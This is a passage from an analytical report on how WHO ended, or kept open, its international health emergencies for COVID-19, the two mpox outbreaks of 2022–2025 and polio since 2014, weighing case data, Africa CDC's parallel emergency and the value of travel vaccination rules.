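Several experts thought ending the emergency made little practical difference. Gitahi said that WHO's classification did not change how countries made their decisions. Hunter expected little effect on policy because almost all countries had been moving away from emergency measures for a year. Gullón and Óscar Zurriaga, then the outgoing president of the Spanish Society of Epidemiology, said the same of Spain. Daily Sabah's *WHO mulls extending public health emergency amid COVID-19 pandemic* had already reported in January 2022 that ending the emergency would have few practical consequences, though many experts feared it would send the wrong signal.

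Wenham was more cautious. She said it is hard to know what ending a PHEIC does because nobody has robust evidence of what declaring one achieves. She and her colleagues had been trying for years to get funding to find out.

Some private agreements did depend on when the PHEIC ended. Pfizer had licensed other manufacturers to make its antiviral drug Paxlovid through the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates such licences for poorer countries. Once the PHEIC ended, Pfizer could collect royalties on sales in the licensed countries not classed as low-income. Charles Gore, who ran the pool, told Ravelo that the rates were fairly low. He was more concerned that manufacturers would give up their licences as demand fell, which could happen whatever WHO decided.

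National measures ended under national law, as they had after H1N1. In *The end of COVID-19*, Bond and McNicholas (2023) described the financial and legislative effects of the pandemic's end on many people in Ireland, where the government was withdrawing subsidies. They criticised the Irish media for barely covering it.

The US public health emergency was independent of WHO's. It ended on 11 May 2023, six days after WHO's, and Fletcher wondered whether this was a coincidence. It largely was, because the Biden administration had announced the date on 30 January, the same day that WHO announced its emergency would continue. The health secretary had declared the US emergency under American law, and it lapsed after 90 days unless renewed. President Biden had already ended a separate national emergency on 10 April, after a vote in Congress.

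The end of the US emergency had far more direct consequences than the end of WHO's. The government lifted most federal vaccine mandates for groups such as health workers, and private insurers no longer had to cover tests in full. Emergency authorisations for vaccines and drugs continued because they depended on a separate declaration.

The United States also lost some of its surveillance when the US public health emergency ended. Laboratories no longer had to send COVID-19 test results to the federal government, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing a national count of cases. Hospitals had to keep reporting admissions until May 2024, and a new federal rule restored that requirement in November. WHO had urged countries to keep their monitoring systems in place, but it could not have preserved these requirements by extending its own emergency.

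## Were the two mpox emergencies ended too soon?

Tedros ended the first mpox emergency on 11 May 2023, six days after ending the one for COVID-19. Fifteen months later he declared another, because a newly discovered strain had spread from the eastern DRC into neighbouring countries. No other disease has returned to emergency status so quickly. Some African researchers argue that the first emergency ended because rich countries no longer had much mpox. Tedros ended the second on 5 September 2025, a day after Africa's public health agency decided to continue its own emergency.

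### The virus and its clades

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, causes fever and painful skin lesions. The virus is closely related to the smallpox virus, so smallpox vaccines give some protection against it. Forest animals in Central and West Africa carry the virus, and people catch it from them or from each other. It has two main genetic branches, or clades, each with two subgroups. The table describes the three subgroups relevant here, based on *Sustaining Mpox Surveillance, Research, and Care Integration in a Post-PHEIC, Resource-Constrained World* (Katoto and Byamungu, 2026).

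| Clade | Origin | Main route of spread | Part in the emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | Congo Basin | Repeated jumps from animals to people | Long-standing outbreaks in Central Africa |
| Ib | Eastern DRC, identified in 2023 | Sex and other close contact | Led to the second emergency |
| IIb | West Africa | Sex, mainly between men | Caused the first emergency |

Clade I has historically killed a larger share of patients than clade II, especially among children and people with weakened immune systems. The danger of clade Ib is less clear. Katoto and Byamungu cite rates of foetal loss approaching 50%, but Brown, von Agris and colleagues (2025) note in *An overemphasis on vaccines for Mpox skewes important lessons from COVID-19* that, across all clades, only 43 of the DRC's 13,244 laboratory-confirmed patients (0.3%) died in 2024. Death rates depend heavily on who gets tested, so comparisons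 between clades are rough.

### What the committee knew in May 2023

The mpox committee, which had split over declaring the emergency in July 2022, met on 10 May 2023 and advised ending it. Eleven of the 15 members attended, according to WHO. Tedros told them that countries had reported almost 90% fewer cases in the past three months than in the three months before.

The big outbreaks in Europe and North America had subsided, but weekly cases worldwide had just risen by 64%, mainly because of increases in East Asia and Latin America, according to CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to mpox public health emergency*. The numbers were small, with 264 new cases in about two weeks. WHO said reporting from Africa was too incomplete to show a trend.

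The committee heard fairly little about Africa. WHO's regional office reported more than 1,500 confirmed cases in 13 countries since January 2022, most of them in Nigeria and the DRC, and had little information on how people were catching the virus. Japan, Nigeria and the United Kingdom briefed the committee on their outbreaks, but the DRC did not.

There was so little data that it was hard to tell whether mpox was rising or falling in the DRC, and the global decline the committee relied on was a poor indicator of the trend there. The day after the emergency ended, Joi noted in *Mpox is no longer officially a public health emergency* (2023) that the virus was still circulating and that people in Africa and Latin America had few vaccines or treatments.

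Counts of confirmed cases also underrepresented Africa, because many patients there were never tested. By 13 August 2024, African countries had reported 2,863 confirmed cases that year but more than 17,000 suspected ones, according to Olaoluwa and Biose (2026), writing for Nigeria Health Watch. Some suspected cases turn out to be another disease, but if the proportions were similar in 2023, the 1,500 confirmed cases represented several thousand people with mpox.

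The committee acknowledged the poor data, the gaps in knowledge about mpox in Africa and the lack of vaccines, medicines and tests in many low-income countries. But it considered these long-term challenges, better suited to a permanent programme than to emergency measures. It also asked WHO to watch for any new event that might justify declaring another emergency.

Some people raised doubts at the time the emergency ended. Nicola Low, the committee's vice-chair, acknowledged "understandable uncertainty about the probability of a large resurgence". Rosamund Lewis, who led WHO's technical work on mpox, warned that a virus still spreading between people could also evolve (Anderson, 2023, *WHO Declares End to Mpox Global Health Emergency*). The AIDS Healthcare Foundation, a campaign group and care provider, predicted that mpox would continue to be neglected, especially in Africa (Shepherd, 2023,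 *World Must Remain Vigilant Despite End to Mpox Emergency*). By September 2023, the *International Journal of Infectious Diseases* had published an article titled *Was the public health emergency status of mpox ended too soon?* (2023).

### Fifteen months without an emergency

Clade Ib was detected in late 2023 in Kamituga, a mining town in South Kivu, where it was spreading largely through commercial sex between men and women. Its mutations showed that it had been passing between people for some time. Katoto and Byamungu report that it then reached the regional capital, Bukavu, the national capital, Kinshasa, and countries to the east, including Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda.

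African countries reported 80,276 suspected cases and 1,340 deaths in 2024, and the DRC accounted for 96% of the cases. According to Katoto and Byamungu, this was more than five times as many cases as in the same period of 2023, and twice as many deaths. On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, declared its first continental emergency. Tedros declared the second PHEIC the next day, after a new committee met.

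WHO's formal advice to governments continued between the two emergencies, since standing recommendations took over in August 2023. The real shortage was of money and vaccines, and it began before the first emergency ended. In May 2023 the committee noted that countries had brought the outbreak under control "largely in the absence of outside funding support" and thought lasting control unlikely without such support.

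Vaccine makers had supplied the United States and Europe early in the first emergency, but hardly any doses reached Africa. WHO's approval process was one obstacle. Brown and colleagues recount that Tedros invited manufacturers to apply for emergency authorisation only shortly before the second declaration. Such authorisation lets Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buy and distribute doses quickly. The DRC did not begin vaccinating until October 2024.

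Surveillance was also weak. In late 2024, only about 30% of patients with suspected mpox in Africa got a test, according to Africa CDC (2025). Testing may have been no better a year earlier, when clade Ib first appeared, so the new strain could easily have spread for months before anyone noticed.

### Did WHO stop when rich countries were safe?

Katoto and Byamungu argue that the WHO ended the mpox emergency too soon in 2023. In their view, the decision reflected the decline of clade IIb in Europe and North America, while clade I remained uncontrolled in Central Africa. They write that African scientists had been raising concerns, but the world paid attention only once the virus crossed borders again. They see a wider pattern in which international emergencies end when the danger to high-income countries falls.

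The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. The 90% fall was mostly outside Africa, and the committee's own report describes African countries that still lacked vaccines, tests and reliable data. But there are two good replies to the claim that ending the emergency was a mistake.

The second epidemic was largely a different event. Brown and colleagues say Tedros declared the 2024 emergency mainly because of clade Ib, which nobody had identified when the first emergency ended. The first emergency concerned an unusual spread of clade IIb between countries that had rarely seen mpox, and that spread had shrunk enormously. The DRC's cases in May 2023 belonged mainly to clade Ia, which had been causing outbreaks there for decades, so it would have been difficult to call them unexpected.

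This explains the second declaration, but much of the epidemic's harm probably came from clade Ia, the older problem that the committee had left to long-term programmes. Akem (2026), in *Global mpox outbreak dynamics during and after the 2024–2026 public health emergency*, counted 144,035 suspected and confirmed cases in the DRC up to March 2026. About 65% of them, and 97% of the 2,047 deaths, were outside the seven eastern provinces that Akem used as a rough proxy for clade Ib. Some of the cases outside those provinces were also clade Ib, since it had reached Kinshasa, and Akem warns that differences in reporting distort the comparison of deaths.

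Clade II also returned. Confirmed cases worldwide peaked in May 2025, when Sierra Leone was reporting more than half of Africa's total. Ngongo, Boum and colleagues (2025) write in *Still not over* that the strain there was related to clade IIb from Nigeria. The second emergency therefore peaked partly because of a relative of the virus that caused the first.

The other reply is that keeping the emergency open would have changed little. In almost ten months it had brought Africa few vaccines and little money, and there is no obvious reason why it would have brought more in another fifteen. Even in Europe and North America, new cases began to fall before vaccines were widely available. According to *Dynamics of global mpox epidemics, 1970–2025*, estimates of the share of cases that vaccination averted in the 2022 outbreak range from almost none to 79%.

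The second emergency, which centred on Africa, gives some evidence against this. Katoto and Byamungu report that the continental response raised more than US$1 billion and expanded laboratory and sequencing capacity more than tenfold. Yet confirmed cases kept rising for nine months after the declaration. Ngongo and colleagues found that African countries had secured only 500,000 of the estimated 6.4 million doses they needed for March to August 2025. The emergency evidently attracted resources, but slowly and in smaller amounts than planners wanted.

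If the first emergency had stayed open, the committee would also have kept meeting about every three months. By early 2024 its members would have had evidence of clade Ib, and Tedros could have widened the existing emergency, as Chan did for polio in 2015. Instead, no Emergency Committee on mpox met between May 2023 and August 2024. But Tedros could have convened one at any time after clade Ib appeared, so this is at least as much an argument for declaring the second emergency earlier as for ending the first one later.

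Brown and colleagues doubt that mpox deserved so much attention. They compare a little over 500 suspected mpox deaths in the DRC in 2024 with around 40,000 deaths from malaria. Their mpox figure looks too low for a full year, since Katoto and Byamungu's numbers imply about 1,300, but malaria deaths would still be far higher. They also cite an estimate that mpox vaccination costs at least US$2.3 million for each death it prevents, and fear that it would divert staff and money from more common diseases. This is a serious objection to the response, but it does not settle whether mpox was an emergency. Under the IHR, that depends on whether an event is extraordinary and could spread between countries, and malaria is neither new nor unexpected in the DRC.

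On balance, ending the first emergency was a reasonable decision about clade IIb. The more serious failures were that Africa got so little help during that emergency, and that so many months passed between the discovery of clade Ib and the second declaration.

### The second ending, in September 2025

In June 2025 the second mpox committee unanimously advised continuing the emergency, according to WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee*. On 4 September the committee advised ending the emergency, and Tedros ended it the next day without mentioning any dissent among the members.

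In remarks published by WHO (2025), Tedros gave three reasons for ending the second emergency. Cases and deaths had been falling steadily in the DRC, Burundi, Sierra Leone and Uganda. Scientists better understood how the virus spread and who became severely ill. The most affected countries had also built up a lasting capacity to respond.

The committee's chair, Dimie Ogoina of Niger Delta University in Nigeria, said that in the parts of the DRC where mpox is endemic, the share of patients who died had fallen from 3.6% to about 1% in a year. Testing had risen from 30% of suspected cases to around 60%, but he called this "still very suboptimal", according to *WHO Ends International Emergency Declaration for Mpox* (Fletcher, 2025). "While we are removing the emergency, we need to keep the urgency," Ogoina said (China Daily, 2025).

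Vaccination had probably contributed less than one might expect from the donations. Donors had pledged nearly six million doses and delivered more than three million to 12 countries, but health workers had given just under one million. This time WHO also dealt with authorisations in advance, as Tedros extended the emergency listing of mpox vaccines and tests on the day he ended the emergency.

Katoto and Byamungu raise the possibility that less testing explains the fall in cases, arguing that the signal for ending an emergency depends partly on how hard people are still looking. The evidence for the months before September 2025 is mixed. Africa CDC reported that testing coverage nearly doubled between late 2024 and mid-2025, whereas Ngongo and colleagues found that it fell slightly, from 57% for 2024 as a whole to 55% in the first 23 weeks of 2025. Over the same period, the share of tests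 that came back positive rose from 39% to 55%, which suggests that many infections went undetected. But neither account shows a collapse in testing, so most of the decline in cases was probably real.

Akem's figures for confirmed cases worldwide show how far the epidemic had shrunk:

| Period | Confirmed cases | Median per month | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–August 2024, before the emergency | 11,403 | 1,203 | 48 |
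| September 2024–September 2025, during it | 61,220 | 4,626 | 223 |
| October 2025–February 2026, after it | 10,115 | 1,610 | 35 |

The world had more confirmed mpox cases in October 2025, the first full month after Tedros ended the emergency, than in August 2024, when he declared it (3,201 compared with 2,311). Better testing may explain part of the difference, and the epidemic was growing in 2024 but shrinking in 2025. Akem calls the ending "an administrative transition" and notes that transmission continued.

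The virus also kept crossing borders. Akem lists 163 travel-related detections of clade I, nearly always Ib. Of these, 93 came during the nearly 13 months of the emergency and 70 in the six months after it, so the rate rose from about seven a month to about twelve. More alert testing may explain part of the rise, and only a tenth of the later detections led to a documented further case. Even so, mpox clearly remained a risk to other states. As with COVID-19, the case for ending the emergency depended on the event no longer being extraordinary. The amended Article 12(5), which sets an explicit test for ending an emergency, took effect two weeks after this one ended.

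### Why Africa CDC kept its own emergency open

Africa CDC's emergency is legally separate from WHO's. Under statutes revised in 2022, the agency can declare a "public health emergency of continental security", which allows it to coordinate the response across Africa, raise resources and support member states. The agency has its own expert committee, the Emergency Consultative Group.

That group met on 2 September 2025, two days before WHO's committee, and unanimously advised continuing the emergency. It reported that weekly confirmed cases had fallen by 52% between the spring and the summer, but considered the trend too unstable. Ghana, Liberia, Kenya, Zambia and Tanzania had seen surges, and the virus had newly entered six other countries, including Senegal and Mozambique. In nine countries more than 1% of patients were dying, compared with 0.5% across the continent.

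The group also worried about losing the emergency status, which it argued preserved political will, helped to raise money and kept countries alert. The United States was withdrawing support from HIV programmes, whose patients are among the most likely to die of mpox. Many countries with heavy outbreaks had still not approved vaccination for children under 12.

WHO and Africa CDC largely agreed on the facts. WHO put most weight on the four countries with the largest outbreaks, where cases were falling, while Africa CDC's advisers gave more weight to smaller outbreaks that were just starting. CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency* reported that Africa CDC officials were encouraged by the trend in the DRC but concerned about Kenya. A week later, cases were rising in Kenya, Liberia, Ghana and Nigeria, according to CIDRAP's *Hot spots shift in Africa's mpox battle as cholera activity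 spikes*.

WHO and Africa CDC also had different questions to answer. An outbreak can be the most urgent health problem in several African countries without being extraordinary for the world as a whole. Africa CDC's advisers also openly treated the usefulness of emergency status as a reason to keep it, which the definition of a PHEIC does not allow. Both decisions were therefore defensible. The drawback of having two emergencies is that governments and donors could cite WHO's decision to justify ending their funding or Africa CDC's to justify continuing it.

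Africa CDC also had a financial interest in keeping its emergency in place, as WHO often does, because it was raising money for the response. But it ended the emergency less than five months later, which suggests that this interest was not decisive.

### How the continental emergency ended

Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, lifted the continental emergency on 22 January 2026, on the group's advice. Gwarisa reports in *Mpox No Longer a Public Health Emergency in Africa* that the grounds were a sustained fall in cases, fewer deaths, better testing and spread that increasingly looked endemic in several places. Between early and late 2025, suspected cases fell by 40% and confirmed cases by 60%. The share of suspected patients who died had dropped from 2.6% to 0.6%. Countries had deployed more than five million vaccine doses, according to Katoto and Byamungu.

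These grounds only partly match the earlier ones. In August 2025 Ngongo and colleagues, most of them at Africa CDC, had listed five criteria for continuing the emergency: how the virus was spreading, how much illness it caused, which clades were circulating, the risk of international spread and the weakness of the response. By January the burden had fallen and testing had improved, but several clades were still circulating, clade Ib had reached Madagascar the month before, and foreign aid had not recovered. Continued spread had been a reason to keep the emergency in September, but by January Africa CDC was treating spread in some countries as endemic, and therefore as a reason to end it. WHO's committee had reasoned similarly in May 2023.

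It is hard to tell what the extra four and a half months achieved. The number of vaccine doses in use rose considerably, but donors had pledged most of them before September. Cases were falling before WHO ended its emergency and kept falling afterwards.

### Mpox since the two endings

Confirmed cases worldwide fell to 1,184 in February 2026, about a sixth of the monthly peak, according to Akem. Nearly 59% of them were in Africa. Katoto and Byamungu report that 31 African countries had 49,176 confirmed cases from January 2025 to 14 June 2026, with 222 deaths among them. Clade Ib caused most of the continent's confirmed cases in the first half of 2026. In September 2026, South Africa's health department reported 22 confirmed cases, 18 of them in the Western Cape. Smaller outbreaks have continued outside Africa, including one in Berlin in early 2026.

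These figures are probably less complete than those from the emergency. Katoto and Byamungu note that surveillance has shrunk since the emergencies ended and that WHO has warned of undercounting. The US aid agency, which had supported laboratories and health workers in many of the affected countries, stopped running programmes in July 2025. Akem looked at the period around the aid cuts but found no proof that they changed the course of the epidemic.

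By 5 December 2026, fifteen months had passed since the second emergency ended, the same length of time as between the end of the first emergency and the declaration of the second. Tedros has not declared a third. That is a point in favour of the 2025 decision, although in 2023 clade Ib had been spreading for some time before anyone identified it.

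## Why has the polio emergency stayed open since 2014?

Governments have committed to eradicating polio, and the polio committee treats any continuing risk of international spread as a reason to keep the emergency open. That standard is stricter than the one used for mpox, where Tedros ended both emergencies while the virus was still crossing borders.

Most people who catch poliovirus never know it. The virus multiplies in the gut and spreads mainly through faeces. At most about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so one paralysed child usually means that hundreds of other people have been infected. There is no cure, but vaccines work well. In 1988 the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate the disease, originally by 2000. By 2013 annual cases had fallen by more than 99%, and only Afghanistan, Nigeria and Pakistan had never stopped the wild virus from circulating (Moturi, Porter and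 colleagues, 2014, *Progress Toward Polio Eradication*).

### The return of international spread

Polio was rare when Chan declared the emergency. By 20 May 2014, countries had reported only 82 wild cases that year. But the committee was worried because the virus had started spreading between countries again. In its statement, quoted in Mobility Management (2014), it contrasted this with the "near-cessation" of international spread from January 2012 until the low season of 2013.

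Wild cases then rose from 223 in 2012 to 416 in 2013. Moturi and colleagues attribute the rise to a 60% increase in Pakistan and to outbreaks in five countries that had been free of polio. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* lists five occasions in 2013 and 2014 when the virus spread over a long distance without any sign of spread in the countries between. Three of the routes were from Nigeria to Somalia, from Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea, and from Pakistan to Syria. The virus also travelled from Pakistan to Egypt, Israel and the Palestinian territories, where it spread silently and turned up in sewage. On the fifth occasion it travelled from Equatorial Guinea to Brazil, where it was detected in one sewage sample.

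Polio was carried across borders three more times between January and April 2014, when it usually spreads least. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership of WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and others, runs the eradication campaign. According to its *WHO convenes International Health Regulations Emergency Committee on polio*, local transmission had nevertheless been falling substantially in two of the three countries that had never stopped it.

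The committee met on 28 and 29 April and unanimously advised a declaration, which Chan made on 5 May. The committee found that the spread was extraordinary, put other states at risk and needed a coordinated response. It also warned that unchecked spread could result in "failure to eradicate" the disease, according to the BBC's *World facing polio health emergency*. Article 1's definition of a PHEIC does not mention eradication. The other findings would have been enough for a declaration on their own, but the warning introduced a standard that has made the emergency much harder to end.

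### What WHO asks of infected countries

The first temporary recommendations divided infected countries into two groups, as Infection Control Today reported. Pakistan, Cameroon and Syria were exporting the virus and had to meet stricter requirements. Seven other countries had wild virus but were not exporting it, and each was to adopt the stricter requirements immediately if it began to. In November 2014 Chan added measures for Pakistan, where transmission was increasing, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *POLIO [to 22 November 2014]* (2014).

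The stricter group now consists of countries with wild virus or with vaccine-derived strains of types 1 or 3, two of the three types of poliovirus. WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) advises them to:

- declare polio a national public health emergency, at the level of head of state or government;
- ensure that residents, and visitors staying more than four weeks, receive a dose of vaccine between four weeks and 12 months before travelling abroad;
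- vaccinate people who have to travel urgently by the time they leave;
- record the dose on an international certificate;
- stop residents without proof of vaccination from leaving, whether by road, air or sea.

If a country's only poliovirus is a type 2 vaccine-derived virus that is spreading locally, the country need only encourage travellers to get vaccinated. WHO recommends keeping these measures for at least six months after the last detection, and longer if a country can't document good eradication work.

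The rules can produce odd results. In October 2025, two sewage samples in Hamburg contained wild virus related to a strain found in Kandahar, Afghanistan, that August. The committee therefore placed Germany in the stricter group alongside Afghanistan and Pakistan. Under that group's rules, the German chancellor should have declared a national emergency and border guards should have stopped unvaccinated residents from travelling abroad. No German government seems likely to do this because of two sewage samples. No further samples from the site tested positive.

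### How vaccine-derived strains came within the emergency

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children shed for a few weeks. The shed virus can immunise people around them. But where many children are unvaccinated, it can keep spreading until it regains the ability to paralyse.

The emergency covered only wild virus until November 2015, when Chan extended it to vaccine-derived strains. Ukraine, Laos and Madagascar were among the countries with outbreaks of these strains that year. Countries were also preparing to remove the type 2 component from the oral vaccine in April 2016. Wild type 2 virus no longer existed, and the type 2 component caused most vaccine-derived outbreaks, so removing it should have reduced them.

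But type 2 strains kept circulating, and children born after the change had less immunity to them in the gut. The committee still lists this widening immunity gap among its reasons for continuing the emergency. Health workers fight type 2 outbreaks with live type 2 vaccine, which can itself start new ones. Since 2021 they have mostly used a more stable version, novel oral polio vaccine type 2. By the end of 2025, countries had given more than two billion doses, and investigators had traced 42 new vaccine-derived strains to it, including 12 of the 13 first detected in 2025. This is a low rate for so many doses, and more than 80% of affected countries stopped their outbreaks with three campaigns or fewer. But new strains will probably keep emerging while health workers still need the vaccine.

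Vaccine-derived strains now cause far more paralysis than wild virus. Countries reported 463 vaccine-derived cases in 2024 and 202 in 2025, nearly all of them type 2. In January 2026 the committee listed 30 countries and territories as infected with some form of poliovirus, compared with ten that had active wild transmission when Chan declared the emergency. The comparison is rough because the counts use different time windows, but the widened emergency clearly covers much more of the world than the original did. Stopping the wild virus in Afghanistan and Pakistan would no longer be enough to end the emergency.

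### What the committee has said about the emergency's length

According to WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, the committee acknowledged "concerns regarding the lengthy duration" of the emergency in October 2020 but called the situation extraordinary, with a growing risk of international spread and a continuing need for a coordinated response. These findings addressed all three conditions for an international emergency in Article 1 of the IHR.

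The best opportunity to end the emergency probably came when the committee met on 3 November 2021. No country had recorded a wild polio case since January, according to WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021). Members were "heartened by the apparent progress", as the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *POLIO Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC)* (2021) records, but unanimously advised continuing the emergency.

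They were right to be careful. On 19 November, four days before WHO published that statement, a three-year-old girl in Malawi became paralysed. Laboratories later identified wild virus related to a strain from Pakistan, and the virus caused eight cases in neighbouring Mozambique in 2022. Declaring the emergency over in November 2021 would have looked premature within three months. But the virus reached southern Africa even though the emergency, with its travel recommendations for Pakistan, was in force throughout.

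In 2023 the committee raised the possibility of using standing recommendations, which do not require a PHEIC, but thought it was too early. The idea does not seem to have advanced. WHO has not issued standing recommendations for polio, although Tedros issued them for COVID-19 and mpox in 2023. The committee's statements from October 2025 and January 2026 mention neither standing recommendations nor the emergency's length.

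One likely reason is that wild cases rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024, and few experts would end an emergency while cases were rising. It is harder to explain why the committee stopped discussing the question in public. In its two recent statements, the committee lists many reasons to expect more international spread, such as unvaccinated children, migration and funding shortages, but does not explain why polio is still extraordinary. This omission is serious because the October 2025 meeting was the committee's first under the amended Article 12(5), which makes the definition of a PHEIC the test for ending one.

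The wording of the emergency has also shifted. Chan's 2014 declaration concerned the international spread of wild poliovirus. By 2020 the committee was advising that the *risk* of international spread was a PHEIC. The spread of 2013 and 2014 had largely stopped by the end of 2016, but the risk lasts as long as the virus is circulating somewhere.

### The latest review

The committee held its 46th meeting on 30 September 2026. It counted 29 wild polio cases so far that year, compared with 52 in 2025 and 99 in 2024, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan. WHO published the committee's statement on 13 November, and the emergency remains open. *Polio*, a page from the British travel health service TravelHealthPro, lists 21 countries and territories whose polio status had changed since the previous meeting. They include Australia, Libya and Madagascar, which were not on the committee's lists in January.

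The fall in wild cases is smaller than it first appeared. In January 2026, the total for 2025 was 40. Border closures had stopped Afghan samples from reaching the regional laboratory in Islamabad since October, and the committee warned that the figures might change. According to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*, Afghanistan had reported 14 more cases by May, 11 of them in people who had become paralysed in 2025. The 2026 figure may also rise as late results come in.

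Reviews have not kept to their three-month schedule. Tedros renewed the recommendations on 10 November 2025 for three months, so they should have expired on 10 February 2026. He did not renew them again until 1 March, nearly three weeks later. The 45th meeting took place on 14 May, but WHO did not announce its outcome until 25 August. The lapse in February drew little notice, which suggests that the emergency now continues out of routine.

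### How the eradication target slipped

The committee's statements usually open with the current eradication target, which has moved over time. WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the target for both wild and type 2 vaccine-derived virus. WHO's *Statement of the Thirty-sixth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023) kept that target in August. PAHO's *Polio Bulletin (Year 39, 13-14)* (2024) and WHO's *Statement of the fortieth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024) both gave new dates.

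| Committee meetings | Wild virus | Type 2 vaccine-derived virus |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2023 | Eradicated by end of 2023 | Outbreaks stopped by end of 2023 |
| March and July 2024 | Stopped and certified by 2026 | Stopped and certified by 2028 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | Stopped and certified by 2027 | Stopped and certified by 2029 |
| January and May 2026 | Stopped in 2026, certified later | Outbreaks stopped by 2028, certified later |

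The rows are not all comparable because some include a date for certification, which comes well after the last detection. The latest targets look earlier than those of 2025 only because they no longer include that date. The target dates for stopping transmission are a fairer comparison. Between 2023 and 2026, they moved three years later for wild virus and about five years later for type 2 vaccine-derived virus.

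The 2026 target for wild virus will almost certainly be missed too. In November 2025 the campaign's leaders saw a "6 to 12 month window" for substantial progress, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026). Twelve months have now passed, and Afghanistan and Pakistan are still reporting cases.

An international health emergency cannot remove most of the obstacles to stopping polio. Afghanistan has had no house-to-house vaccination since October 2024, because of security concerns. Many young children there miss out because parents must bring them to a vaccination site and few of the vaccinators are women. In the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province in north-west Pakistan, insecurity keeps vaccinators from more than 250,000 children. An audit in Karachi found that campaigns were missing more children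 than the programme's own data indicated. In northern Yemen, more than 4.5 million children under five live in areas where nobody has been able to respond properly to a type 2 polio outbreak.

### Did vaccinating travellers reduce the spread?

The best evidence comes from *Modeling the costs and benefits of temporary recommendations for poliovirus exporting countries*, which looked at the five countries that received the stricter recommendations because of wild virus between May 2014 and the end of 2016. Only Pakistan, Afghanistan and Cameroon gave WHO evidence that they had substantially carried out the recommendations, and Pakistan did the most. Apart from continuing spread between Afghanistan and Pakistan, wild virus exported from the five countries caused no known new outbreaks abroad. In the ten years before the recommendations, imported virus had regularly caused outbreaks in polio-free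 countries.

The study offers two other explanations for this result. There was less wild virus to export, perhaps partly because the recommendations spurred governments to act, and polio-free countries may have become better at keeping their populations immune. With only five countries and no comparison group, nobody can separate these effects. The later spread to Malawi and Mozambique also shows that the measures could fail even in the country that had applied them most thoroughly.

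Vaccinating travellers is at least a sensible way to try to stop them from carrying poliovirus abroad, because checking them for symptoms would be nearly useless. A modelling study described in *COVID-19 in comparison with other emerging viral diseases* estimated that travellers carried the virus out of nine infected countries 665 times in 2014, 78% of them from Pakistan. More than 99% of the infections caused no symptoms. If the estimate is roughly right, the virus usually dies out after it arrives, since so few of these journeys led to outbreaks. High vaccination rates at the destination probably matter more than requiring travellers to carry vaccination certificates.

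Writing from Pakistan soon after the policy began, Jooma (2014) criticised it in *Polio Travel Restrictions*. He wrote that it had caused confusion and panic among travellers and was driven more by donors' frustration over missed targets than by science. He argued that vaccinating every air passenger was needlessly punitive and would probably achieve little, because the people who had carried the virus to China, Iraq and Syria had mainly travelled by land. He also worried that an unrelenting focus on polio would strain weak health services and make religious opponents of vaccination more suspicious.

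The point about land routes was fair in 2014, and WHO's current recommendations explicitly cover road travel. It is less persuasive for the virus that later reached Malawi and Germany, which are far from Pakistan and Afghanistan by land. His complaint about fairness has held up better, because Pakistani travellers have needed certificates for years, while the countries that would benefit have little evidence of how much protection the certificates provide.

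### The case for keeping the emergency open

The strongest reason for caution is that a few infections can cause a large outbreak. *Potential for international spread of wild poliovirus via travelers* describes how a single importation from India in 2009 led to 463 confirmed cases in Tajikistan the following year. The virus then spread to Kazakhstan, Russia, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. In 2009 alone, polio returned to 19 African countries that had been free of it. A count of 29 wild cases is therefore a poor measure of the damage the virus could do if it reached a poorly vaccinated population, and funding cuts may be creating more such populations.

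The emergency also provides the legal basis for the travel vaccination recommendations, though that basis is questionable now that they have outlasted the two-Assembly limit. Some of the protection might continue without a PHEIC. India required proof of vaccination from travellers from Pakistan before Chan declared the emergency, around the time India became officially polio-free in early 2014.

There is only weak evidence for supporters' other argument, that the status keeps politicians interested. The committee has repeatedly asked infected countries to declare national emergencies, and in January 2026 it admitted that they had not done so consistently. It also reported that the campaign was short of nearly 30% of its funding. Pakistan's prime minister is directly involved in the campaign, but Pakistan's own polio problem gives him reason to be, with or without a WHO emergency. The funding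 shortfall might be worse without the emergency, but nobody has shown whether it would be.

### The case for ending it

After twelve years, it is hard to call the situation extraordinary in the everyday sense. The same two countries have the wild virus, the committee lists many of the same obstacles each time, and health workers use the methods they have used for decades. Gostin complained about the inconsistency as early as 2016, when Chan ended the Zika emergency but kept the polio one.

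Critics also worry that an emergency that never ends will make people ignore the next one. People have clearly lost sight of the polio emergency itself. *COVID-19 in comparison with other emerging viral diseases* notes that many do not know it is still in force. But there is little sign that it has weakened other declarations. Governments were imposing travel bans within days of Tedros's declaration on Ebola in May 2026, and nobody seems to have treated that declaration as less serious because the polio emergency was still open.

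The more practical objection is that the emergency is poorly suited to the remaining work. Ending polio depends on vaccinating children in Kandahar, Karachi and northern Yemen, but the recommendations mainly concern people who leave those places, and WHO can't compel anyone to let vaccinators in.

### From controlled risk to zero risk

Committees for other diseases have accepted some continuing danger. In March 2016 the Ebola committee advised ending the West African emergency while a cluster in Guinea was still active, because health workers had contained eleven earlier clusters. The wild poliovirus that reached Hamburg in 2025 caused no known cases and disappeared from the sewage within days. By the Ebola committee's standard, this might have counted as proof that the risk was under control, but the polio committee concluded that "until polio is eradicated globally, all countries remain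 at risk".

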